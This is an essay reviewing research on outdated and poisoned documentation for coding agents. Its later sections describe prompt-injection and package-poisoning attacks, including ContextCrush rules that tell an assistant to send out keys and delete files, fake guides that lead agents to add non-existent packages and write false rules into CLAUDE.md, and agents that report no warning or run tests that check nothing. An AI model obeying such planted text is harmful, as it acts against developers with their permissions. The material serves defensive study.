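Tan and colleagues wrote a program, DOCER, that extracts the names of functions, files and settings from a project's README file and wiki. It flags a name that was in the code when someone last updated the page but has since disappeared. In June 2022, 28.9% of the most popular GitHub projects had at least one outdated reference, and these had been out of date for 4.7 years on average. At some point in their history, 82.3% of the projects had had one.

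Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran the same program on the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. It found outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories, but flagged only 1.3% of all the references it checked. When one of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references, 32 were actually outdated. The program also missed references that developers had added after creating the file, so the true share of affected repositories could be higher or lower than 23.0%.

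DOCER only finds names that no longer exist. It would miss a page that describes the old behaviour of `torch.floor_divide`, because the function still exists. To find this kind of mismatch, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, had a language model compare 1,991 functions with their descriptions, across 20 projects and four programming languages. They checked the results by hand and confirmed that 11% of all the functions contradicted their descriptions or failed to do something the descriptions promised. The true share is probably higher, because they could confirm only mismatches that the model had flagged.

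Simply telling an agent to look for mismatches would not work well. With ordinary prompts, models flagged 82% to 97% of the same functions, often because the description left out some detail of the code. Documentation is supposed to be shorter than the code, so most of these warnings were useless.

Skills contain more contradictions, perhaps because a single package can include instructions, scripts and settings. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 contradictions, with at least one in about two thirds of the skills. A chart-drawing skill, for example, named version 6 of the D3 library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another.

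### Can agents keep their own guidance up to date?

If documentation goes out of date because people forget to update it, an agent could update it instead. Duan, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Repo2Skill-Evo* (August 2026) with 105 releases from 57 software projects, mostly AI and machine learning tools.

For each release, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a set of skills describing how to use the previous version. An expert chose the better set and corrected it. The researchers then identified every line that the release had made obsolete, using a program to find candidates and people to verify each one. They found 12,217 obsolete lines, with between 5 and 375 per release and a median of 92. The researchers left out releases that made no guidance obsolete, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often a release makes a skill stale.

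Version 2.3.0 of the web framework Flask, one of the releases, removed a setting called `FLASK_ENV`. The skill for version 2.2.5 mentioned the setting in its instructions, a reference table and a script. An agent that corrected only the instructions would leave a script that still relied on the setting.

Each agent received the old skills and the full list of code changes in the release, and had 50 turns to update the skills. Duan and colleagues scored the result by comparing the lines that the agent deleted or rewrote with the lines that were actually obsolete:

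```
recall    = obsolete lines changed / all obsolete lines
precision = obsolete lines changed / all old lines changed
F1        = 2 × obsolete lines changed / (all obsolete lines + all old lines changed)
```

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so an agent scores well only if both are high. Suppose a skill has 100 lines, 10 of them obsolete. An agent changes 12 lines, including 8 of the obsolete ones. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 67%, and its F1 is 2 × 8 / (10 + 12), or 73%. A cautious agent that changes only 3 lines, all obsolete, has perfect precision but an F1 of 46%. An agent that rewrites all 100 lines has perfect recall but an F1 of 18%.

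All six models worked in the same simple harness, three times per release. These are the averages:

| Model | F1 | Precision | Affected files found | Old lines changed per obsolete line | Runs that used up all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% | 1.01 | 2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% | 1.01 | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% | 2.84 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% | 0.60 | 47% |
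| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% | 0.42 | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% | 0.30 | 69% |

GPT-5.4 caught the largest share of obsolete lines (74.6%), but it changed nearly three lines for every obsolete one. About three quarters of MiniMax-M2.5's edits were to obsolete lines, but it changed only 22.6% of those lines and often ran out of turns.

Finding the right files was part of the difficulty. On 20 of the hardest releases, the researchers told the agents which skill files needed changes, and average F1 rose from 32.8% to 45.0%. The agents still had to work out which lines in those files were wrong, and the best agent scored only 62.3%.

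The score counts an obsolete line as repaired whatever the agent writes in its place, and it penalises harmless rewording of other lines. To check the new text, the researchers had two models grade the finished skills. Both graders put the same three models on top as the score did, but ranked GPT-5.4 ahead of GLM-5.1. The researchers did not test whether agents worked better with the repaired skills. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

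Teams still have a good reason to use such skills. In a side experiment on ten of the projects, GPT-5.4 did about as well with only the skills as with only the source code, and it used about a fifth as many tokens with the skills. But an agent that skips the source to save tokens also loses its best chance of noticing that a skill is out of date.

### Which errors do the most harm?

In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) damaged documentation in controlled ways and measured the effect on the code that models wrote. They used 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries (Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy) and 139 from the popular library pandas. Each model saw a few lines of code and the expected output, and had to supply the missing call. A search program gave it the five documents that best matched the task.

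With intact documents, the models' pass rates on the less common libraries were roughly two to three times as high as without any. The researchers then altered one part of the documents at a time. The table shows the relative change in pass rate, from the least to the most affected of four small or medium-sized models:

| Change to the documents | Less common libraries | pandas |
|---|---|---|
| Code examples deleted | −58% to −75% | −36% to −51% |
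| Prefix added to the function's name in examples | −5% to −37% | 0% to −20% |
| Function's name replaced with a synonym in examples | −3% to −13% | −2% to −7% |
| Function's name replaced with a synonym in the text | −7% to −14% | +1% to −8% |
| Parameters renamed in the text | −5% to −14% | 0% to −6% |
| Non-existent parameter added to the text | −2% to −6% | +5% to −11% |
| Description deleted | +3% to −10% | +7% to −4% |
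| Parameter list deleted | +3% to 0% | +3% to −4% |

Deleting the examples did by far the most damage, but the test exaggerated the effect. The researchers had made each task from the example in the document, so an intact document contained the answer. Deleting examples also made it harder for the search program to find the right document.

A later part of the study avoids both problems. For 133 Ivy functions, Chen and colleagues supplied the right document, but with an example that showed a different use of the function from the one the task required. This time, all four models did better when the example was deleted, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. A fifth model, trained to reason before answering, did slightly worse without it. An accurate example can therefore mislead a model when the task requires a different use, and the weaker models were the most likely to copy the example.

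The wrong parameters did less harm than one might expect, partly because the examples still showed correct calls and Python lets programmers pass values by position, without naming the parameter. If a maintainer renamed a parameter without updating either the text or the example, a model would have nothing correct to copy. The study did not test this case. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) altered the descriptions of tools that agents call and found that stating the wrong type for a parameter was much more likely than other changes to produce calls that broke the tool's specification.

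Missing documentation is less of a problem when a model can read the code. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), a survey, summarises a study in which incorrect documentation greatly reduced models' understanding of code, while missing documentation had little effect. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment had no access to the library's code, so they could not get from it what the documents left out.

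False comments can mislead a model even when the correct code is beside them. In an example from *CodeCrash* (2025), a loop adds entries to a collection named `result`, but a comment wrongly describes the line as changing nothing. GPT-4o worked through the loop step by step and found the correct result, but then accepted the comment and answered that the update had no effect. Its reasoning did not mention the comment. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested models on comments with unintentional errors. These comments were generated from faulty code and described the fault as if it were intended. They did not help the models repair the code and could mislead them.

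### Does running the code expose the error?

A call to a function that no longer exists fails as soon as the program reaches it. Other errors show up only in a test that checks for them. *CASCADE* describes a Java method that was documented as ignoring capitalization when comparing text, but that treated "Smith" and "smith" as different. A program that relied on the documentation would run without any error but miss some matches. According to *CASCADE*, comparing the documentation with the code could fail to reveal the problem, while a test with mixed capitals would reveal it.

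Models that only read the code and documentation also miss some kinds of mistakes more often than others. Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026), in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, inserted mistakes into 456 Java methods or their documentation and asked seven models to find the conflicts. The models noticed 67% to 94% of the mistakes in the documentation. When the documentation was correct and the code was wrong, their detection rate was 21 to 43 percentage points lower. Six of the seven models were about as confident when they missed a conflict as when they found one, so an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should run a test.

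Agents that run code don't always recover from wrong documentation either. Fan and colleagues built 49 tasks, each around one real contradiction in a skill, and compared the original skill with a repaired one. The agents read the skill in 97% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed because it followed the error in 30% of its runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. Repairing the skill helped Claude Haiku the most and made little difference to DeepSeek, which often recovered on its own.

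Newer models recover more often, but they can mistake a failure for a success. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, November 2026) studied three outdated instructions from real projects, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code. The agents fixed 22 bugs, each with the instruction left outdated, corrected or removed, in a total of 732 runs.

One instruction, from the project pyflow, gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running a group of tests. The developers had since moved the tests to another folder, so the command found none and ended with an error. But the agents usually passed its output through `tail` or `head`, programs that shorten output, so the computer reported whether those programs had worked rather than whether the tests had run. In 64 of 80 runs with the old instruction, an agent ran a command that tested nothing, and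 Claude Code never marked such a command as failed. In 19 of 40 runs, Sonnet's first check of its repair ran no tests.

The agents still fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, because they read the message or searched for the tests and tried again. The outdated command mainly caused extra work. Sonnet took 7.8 steps per task with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one, though this difference is tentative because the researchers made many such comparisons. Removing the line saved no steps compared with leaving it outdated. Sonnet still took 7.8, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

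The effect of an outdated line depended on the task. The second instruction gave the wrong folder for a kind of component, and agents looked there in 55 of 80 runs, mostly when the bug report was vague. The third named the wrong file for code that no task required, and agents did not use it in any of the 84 runs.

The agents rarely passed on what they had learned. They told the user about the outdated instruction in only 21 of the 133 runs where they acted on it, and they didn't edit an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Nobody had asked them to, but the next agent would meet the same problem, and a maintainer who saw only a working repair would not know about it.

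### Which should an agent believe?

When documentation and code disagree, it can be reasonable to trust either. The installed code determines what happens when the program runs. In *CASCADE*'s example, the code also did what the developers wanted, and they fixed the mismatch by correcting one word of the documentation. The code was also the better guide to `torch.Size`, which worked for years while undocumented.

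But documentation shows what the maintainers intend to support. An agent that tested `torch.hub.import_module` in PyTorch 1.10 would have concluded that it was safe to use, and the program would have broken in 1.11, when the developers removed the function because it had been made public by accident. Cipollone and colleagues apply the same reasoning in LibEvoBench, where they treat an API as deprecated if it disappears from the documentation, even if it still runs. Documentation can also explain behaviour that looks like a fault, as the upgrade guide did for the overflow error in ArcadeDB.

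When a function's description and code disagree, reading both is often not enough to tell which is wrong. Xu, Wahab and colleagues found a function in Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web APIs, that was documented as returning the highest position in a list plus one, but the code returned the highest position without adding one. Either the description is wrong or the code has a bug, and they argue that nobody could tell which without knowing the project.

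Past repairs don't show whether the code or the documentation was correct, either. Tan and colleagues found that 47.6% of the outdated references that projects resolved disappeared because the code changed, and 39.1% because someone updated the text. They attribute the code changes to developers who deleted many files and later restored them, so the higher figure is little evidence that the documentation was right.

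Agents tend to follow written instructions. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. They asked Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also changed working code to fit the file, which broke the original tests in 17 of those runs.

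The researchers then added a sentence to the user's own settings, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed. Xu and Wu think the agents had favoured the file because a harness presents it as an instruction, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less weight so that attackers can't take control of them by planting text in it. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a direct order to follow the code might have worked whatever the reason agents had favoured the file. Library documentation that an agent looks up also arrives as tool output, so agents may be less likely to follow it than the file.

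A fixed rule in favour of existing code would be a mistake during a migration. Suppose a team decides to replace `torch.lstsq` and puts `torch.linalg.lstsq` in its instruction file before anyone has changed the code. An agent following Xu and Wu's sentence would keep writing the old call, because every existing file uses it. They tested only projects in which the instruction file was out of date, so their results don't show how much damage the rule would do when the code is out of date instead.

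Whether an agent should rely on the documentation or the code's behaviour depends on what it needs to know. To find out whether a call works in a pinned version, it should run the call in that version with inputs that would expose the disputed behaviour. To judge whether the call will survive an upgrade, it should look for the maintainers' stated plans and avoid undocumented functions where a documented one will do. If the documentation and the code still conflict, as in Hoppscotch, testing can't settle which is right because it shows only what the code does. The agent would have to ask the developers, or choose one reading and report the conflict.

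## What happens when someone alters the documentation to mislead an agent?

Poisoned documentation is documentation that someone has altered to make an agent write harmful code or take harmful actions. Unlike a maintainer who makes a mistake, an attacker can word a false claim to look right and put it where agents will find it.

Library changes make false claims in documentation harder to spot. A model trained before LangChain's maintainers moved their document loaders to `langchain_community` had never seen that package's name. If an attacker had edited a page to recommend another package with an equally plausible name, both the real page and the altered one would have contradicted what the model had learned. An agent relying on what it learned in training would reject the real change along with the fake one, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as who published the package.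 Anything that makes agents rely more on fresh text, like Vercel's instruction to prefer the documentation, probably also makes them easier to mislead.

Poisoned documentation can do harm in three main ways. It can recommend a malicious package, whose code may run as soon as the agent installs it. It can present insecure code as the standard way to use a library, which does no damage until someone attacks the finished program. Or it can contain instructions to the agent, which the agent carries out with the developer's permissions.

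### Recommending a malicious package

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, built a collection of programming documents and a search program that gave a model the ten documents closest to each question. They altered documents about popular libraries so that the search program ranked them higher and the text suggested a similarly named package instead of the real one. The attack succeeded if the model's code imported the attacker's package. A real attacker would not know exactly what people will ask, so the researchers prepared the documents with 80% of the questions and tested the attack on the other 20%. These are some of the success rates:

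| Real library and attacker's package | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib, `matplotlib_safe` | 10% | 27% | 26% |
| pandas, `pandas_v2` | 38% | 16% | 23% |
| seaborn, `malware_seaborn` | 47% | 53% | 27% |
| requests, a misspelling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust), a similar name | 67% | 65% | 96% |

Names that suggested a safer or newer version often worked. Misspellings generally did worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to models correcting typos, though a misspelling of scikit-learn still got into 39% of GPT-4o's answers. The individual rates are rough. Those for seaborn are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests the researchers tested only about 15 questions. They also mention a 51% success rate against DeepSeek-R1, but the highest figure in their results table is 47%.

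For `matplotlib_safe` and DeepSeek-V3, the attack's success rate began to rise once more than 3% of the documents about matplotlib were poisoned, which was 0.01% of the whole collection. The 3% is the better guide to the danger, because the search program is more likely to return documents about matplotlib however many others there are. Matplotlib has so much documentation that 3% could be many pages, but an API released last week may have only a handful, so a single false page could be enough. Ye and colleagues expect attacks to work better when a model has learned less about a subject, but they tested only established libraries, so this is still a guess for recently changed ones.

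The models in the experiment date from 2023 to 2025, and they wrote code without installing anything. The researchers had seen no real attacks of this kind. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tests a similar attack through instruction files such as AGENTS.md, using three sets of coding tasks and ten widely used Python packages.

### Teaching insecure code

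Suppose a program lets users download files. A safe version checks that each file is in the permitted folder, and an insecure version skips the check. Both deliver a permitted file correctly, so a test of the requested feature passes either way.

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, tested whether insecure examples spread into new code. They took 85 safe functions in Java and C, introduced a chosen weakness into each, and added comments that falsely described the code as secure. The weaknesses were of ten well-known types. The researchers mixed these functions into a collection of 12,053 safe ones, asked three small open models to write code for the same 85 tasks, and had another model judge whether the chosen weakness was in the result. They repeated the test with CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt:

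| Model | Insecure answers, no defence | Insecure answers, with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |

Code Llama also wrote code with the weakness in 25 of the 85 tasks when the researchers supplied safe examples, so the poisoning accounts for about 54 of its 79 insecure answers. Removing the false comments only reduced the insecure answers from 79 to 77, so a filter for suspicious claims about safety would have missed most of the problem.

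The exact rates depend on the judge. A second judging model found the weakness in all of Qwen's undefended answers, while the first found it in 80%. The attack also depends on guessing what people will ask. The search program found the right poisoned example for all 85 tasks, even after the researchers reworded the questions, but they had written each question to match one example. On 50 unrelated questions, the attack succeeded six times. Questions about library upgrades may be easier to guess than most programming questions, since every project that uses a removed function needs the same replacement.

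Larger models might recognise weaknesses this familiar. Even the small models resisted one type of weakness half the time, and Gadey and colleagues suggest that they often substituted a safer method they had already learned. A model couldn't rely on that habit if a false migration guide recommended an insecure setting that exists only in the new version, but nobody has tested that case.

### Instructions hidden in a documentation service

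The best-documented flaw of this kind, ContextCrush, was in the documentation service Context7. Context7 lets a library's owner add custom rules that tell AI assistants how to use the documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, Context7 passed these rules to agents exactly as written. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library and write rules for it.

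Researchers at the security company Noma demonstrated the danger with a poisoned documentation entry. Its rules directed an AI assistant to find files that hold passwords and keys, send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and delete files from the developer's computer. The attacker would still have needed developers to look up the poisoned library, but the researchers pointed out that popularity rankings and trust scores can be manipulated.

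Noma reported the flaw to Upstash, Context7's maker, on February 18, 2026. Upstash released a fix on February 23 that filters the rules and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

Six months later, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) added the flaw to the US government's database of vulnerabilities and listed versions up to 2.1.2 as affected. Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical, but the record scores its severity at 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The score comes from VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*. It rates the harm to Context7 itself as none and the harm to connected systems as high, and the second rating is what matters to a developer whose agent has access to passwords.

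### The Context Hub test

Noma showed that an attack was possible but did not measure how often agents would obey. In LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Mickey Shmueli tried to measure this for Context Hub, a similar service that supplies agents with API documentation contributed by volunteers. Shmueli develops LAP, a competing project, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test.

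In March 2026, Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects programs to bank accounts. Each guide required a package that did not exist and told the agent to list it as a project standard in CLAUDE.md. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub and gave Claude Code the same task 240 times, with three sizes of Claude model:

| What the agent did (of 40 runs) | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
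|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: added the package to the project's code | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: added the package to CLAUDE.md | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: warned the user | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe: added the package to the project's code | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Stripe: added the package to CLAUDE.md | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe: warned the user | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku used the false package every time without a warning. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package but still added it in the same run. Opus never put it in the code, but it wrote the false rule into CLAUDE.md in 15 of the Stripe runs. That rule could mislead later agents, since agents tend to follow even a faulty instruction file, as they did in Xu and Wu's experiment.

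The test's design favoured the attack. The agents' standing instructions told them to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps, so a high rate partly reflects obedience to the developer. Agents with more neutral instructions might have questioned the guides more often. Shmueli never submitted a false guide to the real service, so the test can't show whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted one. However, LAP reports that the maintainers were approving documentation within hours while proposed security fixes waited for review.

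### Agents outside the laboratory

Attackers may be able to exploit mistakes already in the documentation without altering it. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises a website or its documentation for AI systems. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of 8,265 such files from defence contractors, large technology firms and Fortune 500 companies. Of these files, 120 referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

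The researcher, Alon Hertz, registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when a computer ran them. According to *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026), the first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens more followed. The reports showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent had triggered the installations. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* adds that at least one site was directing visitors to live malware.

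These installations show that agents act on such files in real companies, but nobody knows how many agents read the same text and refused. Most llms.txt files may never be read. Common Crawl cites a study by the marketing company Ahrefs in which 97% of the files were never requested. In its own survey, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, Common Crawl found that a small share of the files contained instructions addressed to the model reading them.

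A more deliberate case became public in October 2026. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found an instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder that told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files took control of Codex and Claude Code.

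### Which false instructions agents catch

A controlled test from July 2026 compared several kinds of attack. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, hid dangerous instructions in ordinary setup files, such as a README or a list of required packages. They asked agents to install what each project needed, with no hint about security, and counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything. The table shows some of the results for four of the nine pairings of model and harness:

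| What the setup files contained | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | GPT-5.5, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 |
| A plausible variant of a package's name | 30/30 | 30/30 | 19/30 | 29/30 |
| An untrusted package source on the same machine | 10/10 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| An untrusted package source on the internet | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
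| A version with a known vulnerability | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Agents were much better at noticing a wrong package name than a wrong package source. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because security advisories in the training data often discuss misspelled packages, while companies have many legitimate reasons to use their own package sources.

The harness changed the results as much as the model did. Opus 4.8 did better against a source on the same machine in Claude Code than in Copilot CLI, where a larger repeat of the test raised its score only to 9 of 30. Sonnet 4.6 did better against a source on the internet in Copilot CLI, where it caught the source in all 10 runs. The researchers credit Claude Code's pause before each command for the first result and Copilot CLI's security instructions for the second. They swapped whole harnesses, so other differences could also have contributed.

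All nine pairings installed the vulnerable versions in every run. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the vulnerability afterwards in 28 of 30 runs, which gives a developer time to change the version. With a malicious package, a warning after installation would be too late, because the package's code may run during installation. Singla and colleagues, whom Bagmar and Saraf cite, found that 2.46% of the version changes in agents' pull requests selected a version with a known vulnerability, compared with 1.64% in people's.

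Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since this test. Forever Security's tests suggest that the problem still existed in October 2026, but they can't show whether newer models resist more often.

### Signatures and pinned versions

A digital signature would let an agent check who published a page and whether anyone has changed it since, but few publishers provide one. In June 2026, webhosting.today's *the file nobody watches* examined 110 llms.txt files from the web hosting industry and found none with a signature or a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. The llms.txt specification doesn't mention signatures or checksums.

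Signatures would help most against a stranger who alters a copy of someone else's documentation. They would not have stopped ContextCrush, because the harmful rules would have come from the library's registered owner. Nor would they have stopped the installations in Hertz's test, because the companies' own files named the packages. Under the LAP proposal, owners would have to prove they control a web domain before labelling their documents as official. That would make it harder to impersonate Stripe, but an unknown library could still include a harmful guide.

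Pinning a reviewed version protects users only if the software confirms that it received that version. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, describes a flaw in four major coding agents that fetched pinned plugins without verifying that the code matched the pinned version. None of these sources measures how much signing or pinning reduces successful attacks, so the case for signing and pinning is based on how they work.

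### Separating reference text from instructions

A harness can mark retrieved pages as reference material and tell the model not to obey commands in them. This directly addresses attacks like ContextCrush, but it does less against false statements of fact, because an agent opens the documentation to find statements like "Version 5 moved this function to a new package." Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which strong defences blocked every explicit instruction to do harm, but the same harmful code got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when it appeared in documentation that the agent reused.

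Agents can learn to distrust a particular kind of text. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, an error message told the agent to install an unnecessary package, and all nine pairings refused in every run. If agents distrusted documentation as much, they couldn't use it to learn about a new version, because that requires accepting some surprising claims.

A model can also look for signs of poisoning. Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to inspect the retrieved documents, the full prompt and the finished code. It caught some attacks, but its success rate was low for individual documents, and checking every one was expensive. Extra security advice, such as CodeGuarder's, reduced insecure answers, but 40% to 71% of the attacks still succeeded.

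Warnings seem to work only against the danger they mention. When Bagmar and Saraf told agents in Codex to scrutinise package sources, detection of a hidden source rose from 0% to 93%, but the agents still installed every vulnerable version. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 already knew about the vulnerability but needed prompting to consider it. Telling it to check versions raised its refusals from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10.

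### Checking packages before installation

The simplest check is to look the package up in the public registry. This would have exposed the invented packages in Shmueli's guides, but it fails once an attacker registers the name, as Hertz did.

Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program that checks a package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities before Claude Code runs an installation command, and blocks the command if anything looks wrong. It stopped 10 of the 11 attacks it was meant to catch, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had missed. It missed the attack in the error message, which named a real package, but the models had refused that one without help. The researchers built the program for these scenarios, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar attack. The program also checks only one installation command, and Python projects can install packages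 in other ways.

False alarms could be a particular problem for library upgrades. The program's name and source checks flagged only 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, but those are mostly well established. A genuine replacement package has few users on its release day and often has a name close to the old one, much like a malicious copy. A list of approved packages would also block a genuine replacement until somebody added it. Ye and colleagues also worry that such lists would make developers even more dependent on a few popular libraries.

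Package checks do nothing about insecure code that uses a legitimate library, or about instructions that never mention a package.

### Limiting permissions and reviewing changes

An agent that has no access to passwords cannot send them to an attacker. This restriction has to apply to the agent, not just to the documentation service. MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026) points out that Context7's two tools could only read. The damage in Noma's demonstration came from the assistant's own permissions. Isolating the agent, with no secrets and limited internet access, would have contained most of that damage, but none of these studies tested such limits against poisoned documentation.

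Isolation also offers no protection once the work leaves the isolated environment. An insecure function stays in the program, and a malicious package on the project's list of requirements will run on the computer of the next developer who installs it.

Somebody therefore needs to review what the agent adds. Bagmar and Saraf found that even a casual request after installation can help. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time when the user asked for a quick security review. The review would be much more useful before installation. They did not test human reviewers, but they cite earlier work showing that developers tend to judge packages by reputation without reading the code. A human reviewer could therefore approve `pandas_v2` for the same reason that a model recommends it.

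Reviewers also can't rely on the agent's summary. In the Context Hub test, Haiku changed the project's requirements in all 80 runs and its instruction file in 71, and never gave a warning. A harness could ask for approval whenever an agent adds a dependency or edits an instruction file, and show the reviewer the page that prompted the change.

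## How should an evaluation separate reading from remembering?

To solve a least-squares problem in PyTorch 1.13, an agent should write `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`. It could arrive at this call by reading the deprecation notice, remembering the call from training, looking up the function in the installed package, or guessing the argument order correctly. A test of the result passes in all four cases, but an agent that reads the notice or inspects the package can adapt to the next release, unlike one that only remembers.

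In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna programming problems with established libraries. With a short prompt, the model passed 85.9% of the tests on average and did not open the library's files in 24% of attempts. With a detailed prompt telling it to study the library first, it almost always opened the files and passed 84.5%. All the attempts that skipped the files involved well-known libraries, and 92% of the resulting programs still imported the library, so the model was mostly working from memory in those attempts.

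A program can also pass its tests without running the code the task asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a reusable library of table components. When the researchers disabled parts of one GPT agent's library, all 29 tests still passed because the demonstration page contained its own copy of the code. The same change to a library written by Claude made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

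### Real changes after the cutoff

The most direct way to rule out memory is to test library changes released after the model's training cutoff. The changes, their documentation and the difficulties they cause are all real. But the test stops ruling out memory once newer models have trained on data that includes those changes. *When LLMs Lag Behind* used changes from after December 2023, which current models could have learned in training. Anthropic's current models have a listed cutoff of June 2026, so in early December an evaluator could test them on only about five months of releases. A comparison of several companies' models would have to use changes released after the latest cutoff among them.

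Fujii and colleagues' system makes it easier to renew the tasks, because it can build a new set automatically when someone changes two dates, one for the old packages and one for the new. The automatic steps produced 1,145 projects, but a person still had to examine 196 of them to find 100 with suitable repairs. Results on the new tasks also can't be compared with earlier results unless the evaluator reruns the older models.

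An older benchmark can still be useful if its makers measure how much the models have memorised. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) did this for a set of coding requests that were nearly all older than the models' cutoffs. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the benchmark's code changes almost word for word. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models reproduced between 1.7% and 9.7%. Those models reproduced code that the same projects added after the models' cutoffs at about the same rate, so many of their matches probably came from predictable code rather than memory. Models did not pass measurably more tasks from projects they had memorised, though this doesn't prove that memory had no effect.

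### Invented changes to a known library

For *CodeUpdateArena*, Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) invented changes to Python functions, so no training data could contain them. They asked GPT-4 to propose each change, such as adding a `reverse` option to NumPy's `argsort`, which returns the positions that would put a list in order. GPT-4 then wrote the changed function, tests for it, and programming tasks in which the change would be useful. After automatic checks and a manual review, 161 changes to 54 functions remained, with 670 tasks.

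A solution counted as using the change only if it passed every test with the changed function and failed at least one with the original. Luo and colleagues' four-state check applies a similar idea to whole projects. These are the estimated success rates for a single attempt:

| Model | Passed, no documentation | Passed using the change, no documentation | Passed, with documentation | Passed using the change, with documentation |
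|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.1% | 2.7% | 63.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.8% | 2.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

When given no documentation, both models solved about half the tasks without using the invented changes. They had no information about those changes, so the 2.7% and 2.9% are rough estimates of how often lucky guesses and faulty tests looked like knowledge. Documentation raised GPT-4's pass rate by about 10 points but its use of the change by 31 points, so the pass rate alone would have hidden most of the documentation's effect on the code. But a solution that works with both versions is still good for most users, so an evaluator should report passing and using the change separately.

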